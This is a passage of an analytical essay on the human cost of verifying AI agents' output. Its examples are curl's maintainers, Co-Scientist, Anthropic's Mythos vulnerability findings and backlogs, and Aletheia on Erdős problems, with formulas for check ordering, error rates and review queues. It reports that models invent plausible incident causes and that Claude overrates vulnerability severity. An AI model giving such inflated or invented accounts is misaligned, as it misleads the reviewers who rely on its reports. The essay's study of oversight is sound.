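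Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through about 9 percent of the output. Much of it is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so a sensible review would require less than 424 hours of reading. But the estimate leaves out the harder parts of a check, such as running the code and thinking about what is missing.

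Employees have responded with what the report calls meta-work, such as monitoring agents, building tools to see what they are doing, writing their instructions and having one agent review another. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive Claude sessions, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. These figures indicate that managing agents has become a substantial task, but they can't be used as the cost per check in the formula, because shares of sessions may not match shares of working time and meta-work includes planning as well as checking.

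According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This waiting matters little unless someone needs the agent's result, and Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The interruptions are probably a more serious problem. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. The engineer has to stop and look at each request to find out how urgent it is.

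Reviewers outside the company also have to check changes from contributors who may not understand them. In the autumn, curl received many more pull requests (proposed code changes) made with AI, so the project limited each contributor to two open at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote, because they paste in long generated explanations instead of answering in their own words. Asking a contributor why a change works is one of the easiest ways to check it, but this fails if the contributor doesn't know. Stenberg still welcomes the newcomers, some of whom have become regular contributors, but by late November they were taking up more of his time than he was used to.

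### Testing an agent's ideas in the laboratory

In laboratory science, a single check can take years. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example involving Co-Scientist, the company's agent for generating scientific hypotheses. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days the agent returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched the team's finding that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.

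The result was remarkable, and checking it took almost no time or money because the laboratory had already done the experiments. Without those years of work, Penadés would have had five plausible explanations and no way to tell from the text which was right. The agent could have saved the team years by pointing it to the right idea at the start, as the account suggests. But the team would still have had to run the experiments that established it, and perhaps others to exclude the four alternatives. So the two days cover only proposing an explanation, while the decade covers finding and proving one.

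The other case required new tests. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed a benefit. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked the fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate.

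By the formula, Co-Scientist's list needed 1.5 cell tests for each drug that worked, which is an excellent rate. But five drugs are too few to show that the agent chooses better than Peltz. If the same five had been split at random, three to the agent and two to Peltz, the agent would have received both successful drugs 30 percent of the time. Google DeepMind also picked these examples to illustrate its own product. And a cell test confirms only that a drug works on cells. Showing that it helps patients would take clinical trials, which cost far more, so the price of a confirmed finding depends heavily on whether the researchers stop at cell tests or go on to trials.

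### When proposing is cheap and checking is not

Google DeepMind draws a general economic argument from such cases. Agents have made ideas abundant and relatively cheap, while testing them still depends on laboratories, equipment and institutions, so validation becomes the bottleneck. Adding the cost of generating a candidate to the formula gives:

cost per confirmed finding = (cost to generate + cost to check) ÷ precision

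When an AI's output costs much less to generate than to check, making generation even cheaper barely lowers the total cost. Stenberg's talk includes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all, at 30 minutes of an engineer's time each, would cost $128,000. Each finding costs about 9 cents to generate and $36 to check. If the scan were free, the total would fall by a quarter of one percent. Contrast Security has a commercial interest in this comparison, and a sensible team might not review every finding. But 30 minutes per finding is low compared with curl's experience.

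The imbalance is worse when one person produces the work and another checks it. Someone can spend a few minutes on a weak report to curl that takes the security team hours to check. In 2025 Stenberg discussed charging reporters a fee that they would get back if their report was sound. He thought it would considerably slow the flow of poor reports, but found it too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money.

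The main reply to the argument is that machines can do part of the checking too. People who reported bugs to curl used to find it hard to write working code that reproduced them, and Stenberg says an agent now does it in a prompt or two. In mathematics, proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof without a person following every step. Google DeepMind and other companies are building automated laboratories, although these suit only some fields, remain expensive and can't make cells grow faster.

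How much this saves depends on what is left for people to do. If reproducing a fault takes one hour of a two-hour check, automating it halves the time people spend, but better reproducers can't shorten the other hour. At curl, people still have to judge whether a fault endangers anyone, and the team has been overloaded despite better reproducers. In mathematics, Thang Luong, who led work on a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs, expects AI to produce results faster than people can review them, which he calls "proof indigestion". He thinks automated verification must become standard and cover reasoning in ordinary language as well as formal proofs.

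Findings that take a lot of time or money to check can still be worth checking if they matter. The curl project joined OSS-Scanner because of the serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September. After assessing November's 45 findings, Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.

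## How the work grows with the number of candidates

An agent can add a candidate to its list in seconds. The reviewer's extra work may be a full check, a small fraction of one, or, if causes can act in pairs, one new check for each candidate already on the list.

This section uses an invented example in which an agent investigates an outage and lists N possible causes. Exactly one is right, and checking each one takes 30 minutes. For now, we assume every check gives the right answer.

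| What the reviewer does | Number of checks | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every candidate | N | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Takes them in random order, stops at the true one | (N + 1) ÷ 2 on average | 3 | 10.5 | 50.5 |
| Follows a ranking whose first choice is right 70% of the time | 1 + 0.15N on average | 1.75 | 4 | 16 |
| Halves the list with each test | log₂ N, rounded up | 3 | 5 | 7 |
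| Checks every pair of causes | N(N − 1) ÷ 2 | 10 | 190 | 4,950 |
| Checks every possible set of causes | 2^N − 1 | 31 | 1,048,575 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

### Checking candidates one at a time

The time needed to check every candidate grows in proportion to the number of candidates. At 30 minutes each, 5 candidates take 2.5 hours, 20 take 10 hours and 100 take 50 hours. Reviewers have to check every candidate when the candidates are separate claims that could all be true, like the 45 findings curl received in November 2026.

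When the candidates are rival explanations of one outage, the reviewer can stop after finding the true one. If the reviewer checks them in random order, the true cause is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to N, so the average number of checks is (1 + 2 + … + N) ÷ N, or (N + 1) ÷ 2. For 20 candidates, that is 10.5 checks, or a little over five hours. Stopping early roughly halves the work, but doubling the number of candidates still roughly doubles the time. Some searches take much longer than the average. With 20 candidates, one in ten takes 19 or 20 checks.

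A ranking helps if the true cause tends to be near the top. If p₁ is the probability that the first candidate is right, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, the average number of checks is:

1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + N × p_N

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) measured how often agents rank the true cause of a cloud fault first. Simple set-ups around a language model did so in 65 to 77 percent of cases, averaged over three mid-tier models. More elaborate published agents did so in 16 to 53 percent of cases, and a random ranking did so in 5.5 percent.

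Suppose the first choice is right 70 percent of the time and the rest of the list is in no useful order. In the other 30 percent of cases, the true cause is equally likely to be anywhere from position 2 to position N, so the reviewer makes an average of (N + 2) ÷ 2 checks. The overall average is 0.7 + 0.3 × (N + 2) ÷ 2, or 1 + 0.15N. For 20 candidates, the ranking cuts the average from 10.5 checks to 4. But the work still grows linearly with N, because the reviewer has to search an unordered list whenever the first choice is wrong. If instead each candidate were half as likely as the one above it, the average would stay at about two checks however long the list became.

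### Probability divided by cost

When some checks take longer than others, starting with a less probable candidate can save time. Suppose candidate A has a 40 percent chance of being the cause and takes two hours to check, while B has a 20 percent chance and takes ten minutes. If the reviewer starts with A, B still needs checking 60 percent of the time, so the two checks take 120 + 0.6 × 10 = 126 minutes on average. If the reviewer starts with B, the average is 10 + 0.8 × 120 = 106 minutes.

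Swapping neighbours in this way gives the general rule. Putting A before B saves the work of checking B whenever A is the cause, which saves p_A × c_B on average. Putting B first saves p_B × c_A on average. The swap doesn't affect the work of checking anything earlier or later in the list, so A should come first if p_A × c_B is larger than p_B × c_A, or equivalently if p_A ÷ c_A is larger than p_B ÷ c_B. Any list that breaks this rule has two neighbours that the reviewer could swap to reduce the average work, so the order that takes the least work on average runs from the highest ratio of probability to work down to the lowest.

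*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013) tested the rule on motorcycle repair, ordering checks by the probability of each fault divided by the time needed to check it. For an engine that idles badly because of its carburettor, one experienced mechanic checked four possible faults in an order that would take 50 minutes on average, by his own estimates of the times and probabilities. His second check was for a clogged jet, which takes 30 minutes and is the cause only about 10 percent of the time, and his third was for an air leak, which takes 15 minutes and is the cause more than half the time. The rule's order cut the average to 32 minutes. Across two mechanics and five symptoms, the rule saved an average of 14 percent of the time, and it still saved time when the estimates were off by a factor of up to about 2.5.

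The two mechanics agreed on which checks took longest but disagreed sharply about the probabilities, and even ranked the same faults in different orders. A reviewer probably also has a fair idea of how long each check takes, but has only the agent's estimates of how likely each candidate is. If those estimates are pure guesswork, the reviewer might as well treat the probabilities as equal, which reduces the rule to doing the quickest checks first.

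*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) includes the cost of repair in its calculation, but this cost doesn't affect the order of checks because the faulty part has to be repaired whenever it is found. The derivation, like Kalagnanam and Henrion's, requires that exactly one candidate is right, that a check settles whether a candidate is right, and that no check makes another cheaper.

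### Tests that eliminate many candidates at once

Software developers often know that a program worked in one version and fails in a later one, with hundreds of changes in between. Git, a widely used program for recording changes to code, has a command that picks the version in the middle for the developer to test. If that version works, the fault came in later, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Each test therefore rules out half the remaining changes. If there are N candidates at the start, N ÷ 2^r remain after r tests, so finding the faulty one takes about log₂ N tests. In an example in Git's documentation, 675 versions are left to test and the estimate is roughly 10 steps. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 338 on average.

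With this method, a list of 100 candidates needs only two more tests than a list of 20. But it works only for candidates that the reviewer can test in groups, such as changes in a known order or features that an engineer can switch off together. If a list contains a configuration error, a failing disk and a surge in traffic, there may be no test that splits it in half.

A single test can still eliminate many candidates. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a computer that can't print over a network. If it can print to a local printer, the user can rule out many faults in the computer itself. In the ticket example, the replay on the old version would have ruled out every explanation that blamed the release, even if there had been twelve.

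Breese and Heckerman also show how to decide whether such a test is worth running. The reviewer adds the time the test takes to the average time the search would then take, across the test's possible results, and compares the total with the average search time without the test. A test that splits N equally likely candidates in half reduces the average search from (N + 1) ÷ 2 checks to (N/2 + 1) ÷ 2, a saving of N ÷ 4. With 20 candidates, the test is worth running if it takes less time than five ordinary checks, or two and a half hours. With 100 candidates, the limit rises to 25 checks, or twelve and a half hours.

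A mistake does more harm in halving than in checking candidates one at a time, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains the true cause. If each test has a 5 percent chance of misleading the reviewer, a five-test search fails 23 percent of the time and a seven-test search 30 percent. Intermittent faults are especially risky because a bad version may work during the test. Repeating each test helps with these faults, and separately checking the last remaining candidate will often reveal that the search failed.

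### When causes act together

If an outage requires two causes together, the reviewer may have to consider pairs of candidates. There are N choices for the first cause and N − 1 for the second, but multiplying them counts each pair twice, so there are N(N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. At 30 minutes each, checking the 190 pairs from a list of 20 candidates would take 95 hours. If any number of causes might be involved, each candidate can be either in or out of the set, which gives 2^N − 1 possible sets after excluding the empty one. For 20 candidates, that is more than a million sets.

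Breese and Heckerman consider it unlikely that two parts of a device will fail at the same time. This is reasonable for a printer, but less so for a large online service, where Palcuie found that incidents nearly always have several contributing factors.

The reviewer can often avoid checking every pair. Suppose the candidates are changes that engineers can undo in a copy of the system. If the failure occurs only when two of them are present, undoing either one stops it, so undoing each change in turn finds both in N tests. If either change is enough by itself, undoing one leaves the other in place and the failure continues. In that case the engineers can undo all the changes and then restore each one alone, which takes another N tests. For 20 candidates, the two rounds take 40 tests instead of 190. Both rounds can miss more complicated combinations, such as when either of two separate pairs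 could cause the failure. Teams that find nothing after both rounds have to test larger groups.

### How errors add up

Real checks sometimes pass a wrong candidate. Let a be the false pass rate, and suppose that the agent's whole list is wrong. The reviewer correctly rejects one candidate with probability 1 − a, and rejects all N with probability (1 − a)^N if the errors are independent. The chance of accepting at least one wrong candidate is therefore:

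1 − (1 − a)^N

A false pass rate of 5 percent sounds respectable. Over 20 wrong candidates, it gives a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one.

Now suppose that one candidate is true and the check accepts it with probability s. Over many such lists, the reviewer accepts s true candidates and a(N − 1) wrong ones per list on average, so precision, the share of accepted candidates that are right, is:

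s ÷ (s + a(N − 1))

The table uses s = 90 percent and a = 5 percent.

| | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting at least one, if all N are wrong | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| Precision, if one is true and the reviewer checks them all | 82% | 49% | 15% |
| Chance that the first candidate accepted is the true one, random order | 81% | 58% | 18% |
| The same, with a ranking whose first choice is right 70% of the time | 87% | 80% | 68% |
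| False pass rate that holds the total error at 5% | 1.0% | 0.26% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally careful in all three columns. Precision falls because the longer lists contain more wrong candidates for each right one. The problem would not show up in an overall accuracy score, since a reviewer who rejected all 100 candidates would score 99 percent while missing the only right one.

The third and fourth rows describe a reviewer who stops at the first candidate that passes. A good ranking saves this reviewer time and improves the result, because fewer wrong candidates come before the right one. With 100 candidates in random order, the reviewer will usually accept a wrong one long before reaching the right one.

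Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to AI-written mathematics in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They use an AI filter to discard bad solutions and count how many of the rest an expert must read for each valid one. This number is the reciprocal of the filter's precision. When one solution in N is valid, it equals 1 + a(N − 1) ÷ s. If the filter had the error rates in the table, an expert would read about 1.2 solutions for each valid one from lists of 5, 2.1 from lists of 20 and 6.5 from lists of 100. Halving the filter's false pass rate would reduce the last figure to 3.75.

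The last row of the table answers a different question, namely how strict each check must be to keep the chance of any false pass at 5 percent. Setting 1 − (1 − a)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for a gives:

a = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

For 20 candidates this is about 0.26 percent, or one error in 390 wrong candidates. Dividing 5 percent by N, known as the Bonferroni correction, gives nearly the same answer (0.25 percent). It keeps the overall chance of an error at or below 5 percent even if the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

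Demanding high precision leads to almost the same standard. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses an AI system that generates candidates, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, new ones become rarer, and at a false pass rate that was once harmless, errors start to pass the check faster than discoveries. In the notation used here, at most a share f of the accepted candidates will be wrong if a is no higher than s × f ÷ ((1 − f)(N − 1)). For f = 5 percent, the limit on a is 1.2, 0.25 and 0.05 percent for the three sizes.

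A second check that relies on different evidence can bring a reviewer to one error in 390, which concentrating harder probably can't. If each check passes 5 percent of wrong candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent of wrong candidates pass both. The second check adds little work because the reviewer applies it only to candidates that passed the first, on average fewer than two from a list of 20. A list of 100 needs a third check to meet its standard, and the second and third rounds together add about seven checks to the original 100. However, each further check may reject the true candidate. If each check passes the true candidate 90 percent of the time, it survives two checks 81 percent of the time and three checks 73 percent. For a restart that engineers can reverse, the extra checks would often not be worth that risk.

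### Candidates that share an assumption

Twenty candidates may be versions of one idea. If they all rest on the assumption that the release caused the problem, a reviewer who refutes it can reject the whole list, but one who wrongly accepts it may pass all 20. In the extreme case, the reviewer's errors on the 20 candidates always occur together. The chance of at least one false pass is then 5 percent, compared with 64 percent if the errors are independent, but each failure lets through 20 wrong candidates. The average number of false passes is the same in both cases, so the precision formula still holds over many lists.

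Shared errors do more damage when the reviewer relies on agreement between models as a second check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with 91 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer 98 percent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Mixing models removes only part of the overlap. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) traced most of the shared errors in its tests to questions that were hard for every model. If two checks each pass 5 percent of wrong candidates, and the second passes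 half of the wrong candidates that the first passed, then 2.5 percent of wrong candidates pass both, ten times the rate if the checks' errors were independent.

Agreement can still be useful for ordering a list. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in Volvo's driverless trucks. Several copies of one model investigate separately, each with a different diagnostic method, and the system ranks a hypothesis higher when more copies reach it. The person who reported the fault often has a theory about it, which only one copy is given so that it can't mislead the others. In eight of the nine incidents where an engineer accepted a hypothesis, at least two copies had contributed to it. The ninth hypothesis came only from the copy that had the reporter's theory, and both engineers who judged the results gave it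 full marks. In another incident, only one copy found the fault, so the system ranked its hypothesis third. A reviewer who considers only hypotheses that several copies agree on would miss cases like these.

### When the true cause is missing

All the search averages so far assume that the true cause is on the list. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the probability that the true cause is on the list by the probability that it ranks high enough if it is. They examined 98 faults in water and building systems, and for each one listed the 15 sensors whose readings had risen furthest above normal. The true cause was missing from the list in 53 cases. In 43 of those, the reading at the source had not risen at all, so only the fault's effects stood out. The same method almost never missed the cause in standard tests on cloud software, where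 researchers inject faults that make the faulty service's own readings jump.

If the cause is missing from the list, the reviewer works through all N candidates and, with 20 candidates and a 5 percent false pass rate, has a 64 percent chance of accepting a wrong one. The probability that the cause is missing also rises as the search goes on. Suppose it is one third at the start and the other two thirds are spread evenly over 20 candidates. After the reviewer has correctly ruled out ten, the cause is as likely to be missing as to be among the remaining ten. After 15, it is twice as likely to be missing. Breese and Heckerman allow for this by including an "all other" fault with its own probability. A reviewer can do the same by adding a line for "something else" and going back to the agent, or to colleagues, when it becomes the leading candidate.

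A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the cause. On the water treatment system that Muhammad and colleagues studied, going from 5 candidates to 15 raised the chance from 33 to 53 percent. Choosing the 15 in three different ways (by the size of the change, by how early it came, and by whether a device had switched state) raised it to 67 percent with no extra checks. It therefore makes sense to vary how the candidates are chosen before asking for a longer list.

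### When the agent ranks by plausibility

An agent's ranking may reflect how convincing each explanation sounds. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models asked to explain cloud incidents often invent plausible causes or repeat the symptom as if it were the cause. In one incident, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, but the model blamed a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database". An explanation that vague fits nearly all the evidence, so it can easily rank first.

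A misleading ranking makes more work for a reviewer than no ranking. If the true cause always falls somewhere in the bottom half of 20 candidates, a reviewer who starts from the top needs 15.5 checks on average, five more than in random order. Muhammad and colleagues saw how a ranking can mislead when they ranked every sensor by the size of its deviation. In the water and building systems, the true cause did not rank first in 79 to 100 percent of faults, because the effects of a fault can produce larger deviations than the fault itself.

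A team can test a ranking by recording where the confirmed cause appeared in past lists and comparing its average position with (N + 1) ÷ 2, the average if the N candidates were in random order. If k of the candidates are acceptable, the average position of the first acceptable one in a random order is (N + 1) ÷ (k + 1). This is because the k acceptable candidates divide the others into k + 1 groups of equal average size, and the reviewer checks only the first group before reaching an acceptable candidate.

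Seegers and colleagues made this comparison for 12 past incidents. Two engineers judged the system's top three hypotheses for each incident against the known fix, without seeing their ranking. One engineer accepted at least one hypothesis in nine incidents, and the top-ranked hypothesis was acceptable in seven of those, compared with 4.7 expected by chance. The other engineer accepted a hypothesis in only four incidents, and the ranking did no better than chance. So the evidence that this ranking works comes from one person's judgement of nine incidents. A single agent that ranked its own hypotheses looked even less reliable, because its second choice pointed to the right part of the code more often than its first.

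Counting positions in a ranked list treats every check as equally expensive. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) instead scores a diagnostic model by the total cost of the search its probabilities lead to. This penalises a model heavily for placing a wrong candidate near the top when that candidate is expensive to check.

### Queues

Candidates from different incidents compete for the same reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can complete 10 checks a week on average. The simplest standard model of a queue has candidates arriving at random times at a steady average rate, and the reviewer taking them in order of arrival. The time per check varies randomly, with many short checks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). In this model, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, the average wait before a check begins is:

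arrivals ÷ (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

| Arrivals per week | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 weeks (2 working days) | 3.2 |
| 9.5 | 1.9 weeks (9.5 working days) | 18 |
| 11 | No stable average; it keeps growing | Grows by about 1 a week |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a week adds 19 percent to the work and makes the wait almost five times as long. The reviewer has spare time in both cases, but can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. With 11 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing. After a year, about 50 candidates are waiting, and a new one waits about five weeks.

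Longer lists can quickly push a team over this limit. With two incidents a week and four candidates to check for each, the reviewer has eight checks a week. One more candidate per incident raises that to ten, which equals the reviewer's capacity, and at that point the model's average wait grows without bound. Real waits may be longer than the model predicts because an agent's candidates arrive in batches.

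The wait also depends on how much the checks vary in length. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula to study people reviewing AI output. With 8 arrivals a week, the wait would halve to one working day if every check took the same time. Occasional very long tasks lengthen the wait. In one of the paper's examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour, while reviewing an AI's draft takes half an hour plus, in 15 percent of cases, a long repair after an error slips through. Tasks take 51 minutes on average with AI, but if one arrives every two hours on average, the wait is about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. The wait is shorter with AI only when tasks arrive at more than about three quarters of the rate that people could handle by hand.

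The model also predicts that reviewers will check less as the queue grows. Each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who is trying to limit the total cost passes more of the moderately risky drafts unread and spends less time on the others. This would raise the false pass rate when there is most to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes capping the review time an institution commits to in each period, so that the checks it does carry out stay thorough. The paper acknowledges that the cap doesn't limit the backlog. If candidates keep arriving faster than the team can review them, the team has to turn some away, find more reviewers or make each check shorter.

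### What to ask the agent for

A reviewer who trusts the agent's ranking should usually ask for a short list first, and for more candidates only if those fail. This loses nothing, because the reviewer checks the candidates in the same order either way. The rest of the list is also seldom needed: with the ranking in the example, the first 5 of 20 candidates include the true cause 76 percent of the time. A short list is especially useful when the queue is close to capacity or when accepting a wrong cause would do serious harm. If past lists have often left out the true cause, a short list is a poor choice, and the reviewer should ask for candidates of different kinds instead.

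Asking for a ranking is most useful when only one candidate can be right and some checks take much longer than others. The agent should give a probability for each candidate, and the reviewer should then reorder the list using an estimate of each check's time. If the agent's past rankings have done no better than chance, the reviewer can ignore the probabilities and start with the quickest checks.

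A test that splits the list of candidates becomes more valuable as the list grows. With 5 candidates, such a test saves only about one check, so checking them one at a time is usually simpler. With 20 or more, the reviewer should first ask the agent which single observation would eliminate the most candidates, and what result to expect under each candidate. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent designed to work this way. When a pump starts only intermittently, for example, the agent looks for evidence that distinguishes the possible causes instead of settling on the pressure switch, which a user might suspect first.

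When an agent lists N separate findings, such as vulnerabilities in a program, confirming one gives little evidence about the others. A ranking can put the serious ones first, but a team that wants to know which findings are true still has to check all N.

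## What happened to long lists of AI findings

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a list of 23,019 findings from running its model Claude Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. In April the company had also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations (about 50 by late May) access to the model so that they could look for vulnerabilities in their own software.

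### From 23,019 findings to 1,094

Mythos rated 6,202 of the findings as high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of the 1,752 that people had assessed, they judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real vulnerabilities and agreed that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical.

The reviewers therefore disagreed with the model's rating of 658 findings. Of these, 165 were not valid vulnerabilities, and the other 493, or three quarters, were real but less serious than Mythos's rating indicated. Another 4,450 of the 6,202 highly rated findings were still waiting for review. Anthropic expected reviewers to confirm these at the same rate, which would give nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities in all. That estimate is too high if the reviewers started with the most convincing findings.

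Six outside security firms do most of the triage. They reproduce each bug and rate its severity again. If the bug is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic took particular care over these reports because maintainers were already receiving many poor ones written with AI, as curl had in 2025. Even so, several maintainers told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A patch for a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average.

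Other maintainers asked to receive findings directly, before a firm had checked them. By May 22 Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked findings, including 175 that Mythos rated high or critical. This avoids the wait for a firm's check, but the maintainers then have to weed out the false findings themselves.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs by that date, and that projects had patched 75 of them. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a vulnerability, and much of that time remained. Some projects fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who already had too much to do.

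### The same list in November

Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard that counts findings of every severity. The table compares its totals for May 22 and November 2. The May 22 totals come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per week |
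|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and judged 94.2 percent of them valid. But candidates were arriving more than three times as fast as the firms confirmed them, and Anthropic was reporting more than six findings for every one that a project patched, so both backlogs kept growing. At 23 patches a week, the projects would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 reported findings still open, even if Anthropic reported no more.

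The weekly figures are approximate, partly because Anthropic has corrected its totals. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the number of findings reported to maintainers fell between October and November because the company discovered that many duplicated its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates.

The 90-day period explains less of the shortfall than it did in May, because it had ended by August 20 for every bug reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches had fixed bugs in that first group of 1,596, about 60 percent of the group would still have been open in November. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and maintainers may have decided that some bugs weren't worth fixing, but a delay this long suggests a shortage of people.

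Another backlog lies between the security firms and the maintainers. Of the 6,009 findings confirmed as valid, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. (The other 3,225 in the reported total went to maintainers without this review.) Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. If it hired more firms to review candidates and changed nothing else, more findings would be waiting to be reported.

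The 94.2 percent is also based on a generous definition of success. It includes bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because the faulty code usually can't be reached. The firms decide what counts as valid, usually before the maintainers have seen the report. Curl's maintainers, by comparison, accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos reported to them in May. Anthropic calls the number of valid findings only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to show results.

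### VulnCheck's criticisms

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. A new entry shows only a date and a hash, a code computed from the details of the finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they haven't changed. The ledger lets outsiders check some of the company's claims without revealing vulnerabilities that are still open.

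In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger of Anthropic's findings around the start of September. It had 2,736 entries, about 10 percent of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had announced by then. Projects had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity also found 18 bugs that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the time spent on those reports was largely wasted. This will probably happen more often as findings wait longer to be reported.

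Anthropic doesn't dispute that most of its findings are still waiting, and it describes human triage as the "rate limiting step". Since Garrity's count, the ledger has grown to 7,349 entries as of November 2, but that is only 19 percent of the candidates.

Garrity also argued that Claude overrates severity. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. So the maintainers agreed with at most 56 percent of Claude's high or critical ratings. The security firms had agreed with Claude somewhat more often in May, when they upheld its rating for 69 percent of the valid findings they assessed. The two samples differ, since maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, but both indicate that a team shouldn't schedule its work by Claude's ratings alone.

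His doubts about the share of valid findings are less convincing. He questioned Anthropic's figure, then 91.4 percent, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false finding, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and the edited version needs a new hash. And there may be few fixes only because maintainers are slow.

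Garrity's last complaint was that the totals didn't agree. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings but the ledger showed 202, and the separate lists of public advisories didn't match the ledger either. VulnCheck had noticed a similar gap in June, when the ledger listed 27 fixed vulnerabilities but 88 advisories had been announced. Anthropic lists an advisory only after the finding's disclosure period has closed, which may explain some of the missing advisories but doesn't obviously explain the missing fixes. Anthropic removed duplicates in November, which suggests that Garrity was right to be wary of the totals.

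VulnCheck sells data and tools for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if customers believe that raw lists of findings are unreliable. Anthropic benefits if its model appears accurate. Garrity's counts came from a public ledger, which makes them easier to check than the security firms' private verdicts.

### 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems. Since 2023 Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems the site listed as open in December 2025.

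Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in AI verifier screens them. The screening left 212 answers that might be correct. The team relied on it because they couldn't have read an answer to every problem, but nobody knows how many good answers it lost among the other 488.

A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then filtered the 212 answers quickly and kept 27 for experts to examine closely. The team eventually reached a definite verdict on 200 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous. Of the 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Since only 27 answers went to the experts, the quick filter must have removed at least 36 technically correct ones, presumably because they plainly answered the wrong question.

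People therefore had to look at about 16 answers for each one that counted. They could also disagree about whether an answer was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's answer to problem 1051, which became the study's most substantial result. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because it justified an important step with a vague appeal to "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the published paper uses a proof from another run.

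### Correct answers to the wrong question

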